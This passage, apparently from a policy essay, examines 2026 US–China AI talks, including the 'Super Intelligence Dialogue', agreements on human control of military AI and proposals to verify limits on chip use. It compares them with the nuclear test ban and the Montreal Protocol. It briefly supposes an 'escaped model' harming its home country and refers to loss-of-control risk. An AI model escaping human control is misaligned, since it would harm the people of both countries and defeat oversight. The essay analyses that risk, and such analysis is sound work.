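The Hugging Face attack in July gave Beijing another reason to talk. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said that China was watching such incidents "very closely" and seemed readier to discuss an agreement as it fell behind. He also said that Xi had named loss of control as a risk in a July speech. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, replied that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution. A government that fears losing control of AI might just impose stricter controls at home.

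The US and China held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). One drawback of this setting is that neither Bessent's Treasury nor the Chinese finance ministry, whose vice-minister China had proposed as his counterpart, specialises in AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and define thresholds, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

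After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. The two countries already have a military hotline, and American officials have complained that China often doesn't answer it.

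The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange comes closer to what the developers want than anything else the two governments have discussed, but it would not oblige either country to delay a model that failed a test.

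Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but in the same interview he described the agreement as covering only a "major military operation" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The difference matters for weapons such as drone swarms, because a small strike without human approval would break the first version but not the second.

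Xi was reportedly more general, saying the countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither government has said how the military understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

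### Five points of comparison

| Case | Visible incident | Independent evidence | Industry's position | Verifiability | Mutual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the bomb, 1944–45 | None until Hiroshima | Little, because of secrecy | No private industry; project scientists disagreed | No system existed | Real, but neither side trusted the other |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Sputnik | Poor until satellite photographs | Air force and missile makers gained from the fear | Poor until 1961 | None sought |
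| Test ban, 1963 | *Lucky Dragon*, then Cuba | Strong on fallout | Many weapons scientists opposed it | Good, without inspections | Less fallout, less tension |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone hole | Strong | DuPont backed limits from 1986 | Good, with few producers | Large for every country |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | None | Not needed | Not involved | None | Clear, at almost no cost |
| US–China AI dialogue, 2026 | Mythos, then Hugging Face | Good on hacking | Developers want safety talks and an American lead | None so far | Fewer misunderstandings |
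| Amodei's pacing plan, 2026 | The same | Weak on extinction | Leading developers support it in part | Not yet possible with China | Disputed |

Visible incidents seem to make governments act, but they don't guarantee restraint. Oppenheimer did not get the agreement he wanted even after Hiroshima, and Sputnik sped up the race between the United States and the Soviet Union. How governments act depends on what people think the incident revealed. The Hugging Face incident could persuade one official that models need tighter control and another that America needs better cyberweapons than China.

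DuPont's support was valuable, but leaders agreed to the test ban against the advice of prominent weapons scientists such as Edward Teller. Industry support also helps less when a company attaches conditions that the rival won't accept. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said in September that "you cannot do safety from second place", the Los Angeles Times reports, but Chinese officials could say the same about their own country.

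Verification and mutual benefit better distinguish the cases where leaders acted from those where they didn't. Kennedy and Khrushchev banned the nuclear tests they could detect from outside each other's borders and left out the ones they couldn't. Nobody can verify the 2024 statement, but neither side gave up anything it wanted by making it. The more a country could gain by cheating, the more verification an agreement needs, so an agreement to pace AI development would need a great deal.

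In every case where rivals agreed, they could keep competing. The superpowers kept building warheads, DuPont sold substitutes, and the United States tightened its chip rules in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Amodei is asking governments to limit the competition, so his request is closer to Bohr's than to the test ban. A narrower request, such as shared tests for dangerous hacking ability, would be more like the agreements that succeeded, but it would do less about the danger he describes.

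### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear test in the air leaves radioactive dust that other countries can sample, and CFCs leave traces too. In 2018 scientists detected unexplained emissions of one banned CFC, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace, but it needs large numbers of chips, which inspectors could count. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check whether a data centre had broken an agreed limit. Someone would still have to inspect the rival's chips, and disagreement over inspections on Soviet soil prevented a complete nuclear test ban. Senior American officials doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an AI agreement with China, according to the Los Angeles Times.

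DuPont also earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and could sell customers substitutes, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI earn almost all of their revenue from their models. No safer product would give a customer or an army the same advantage as a more capable model.

In one respect AI should be easier to negotiate over than the bomb, because an escaped model, like fallout, could harm the country it came from. But the comparison works only if both governments believe an escape is likely, whereas governments could measure fallout.

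The largest difference between these cases and AI may be the time available to act. Nine years passed between the fallout on the *Lucky Dragon* and the 1963 test ban, and 13 between Molina and Rowland's paper and the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Amodei fears serious damage from AI within 6 to 12 months. Governments would then have to act much faster than they did in either case, though they would have roughly as long if the damage came a decade later than he fears.
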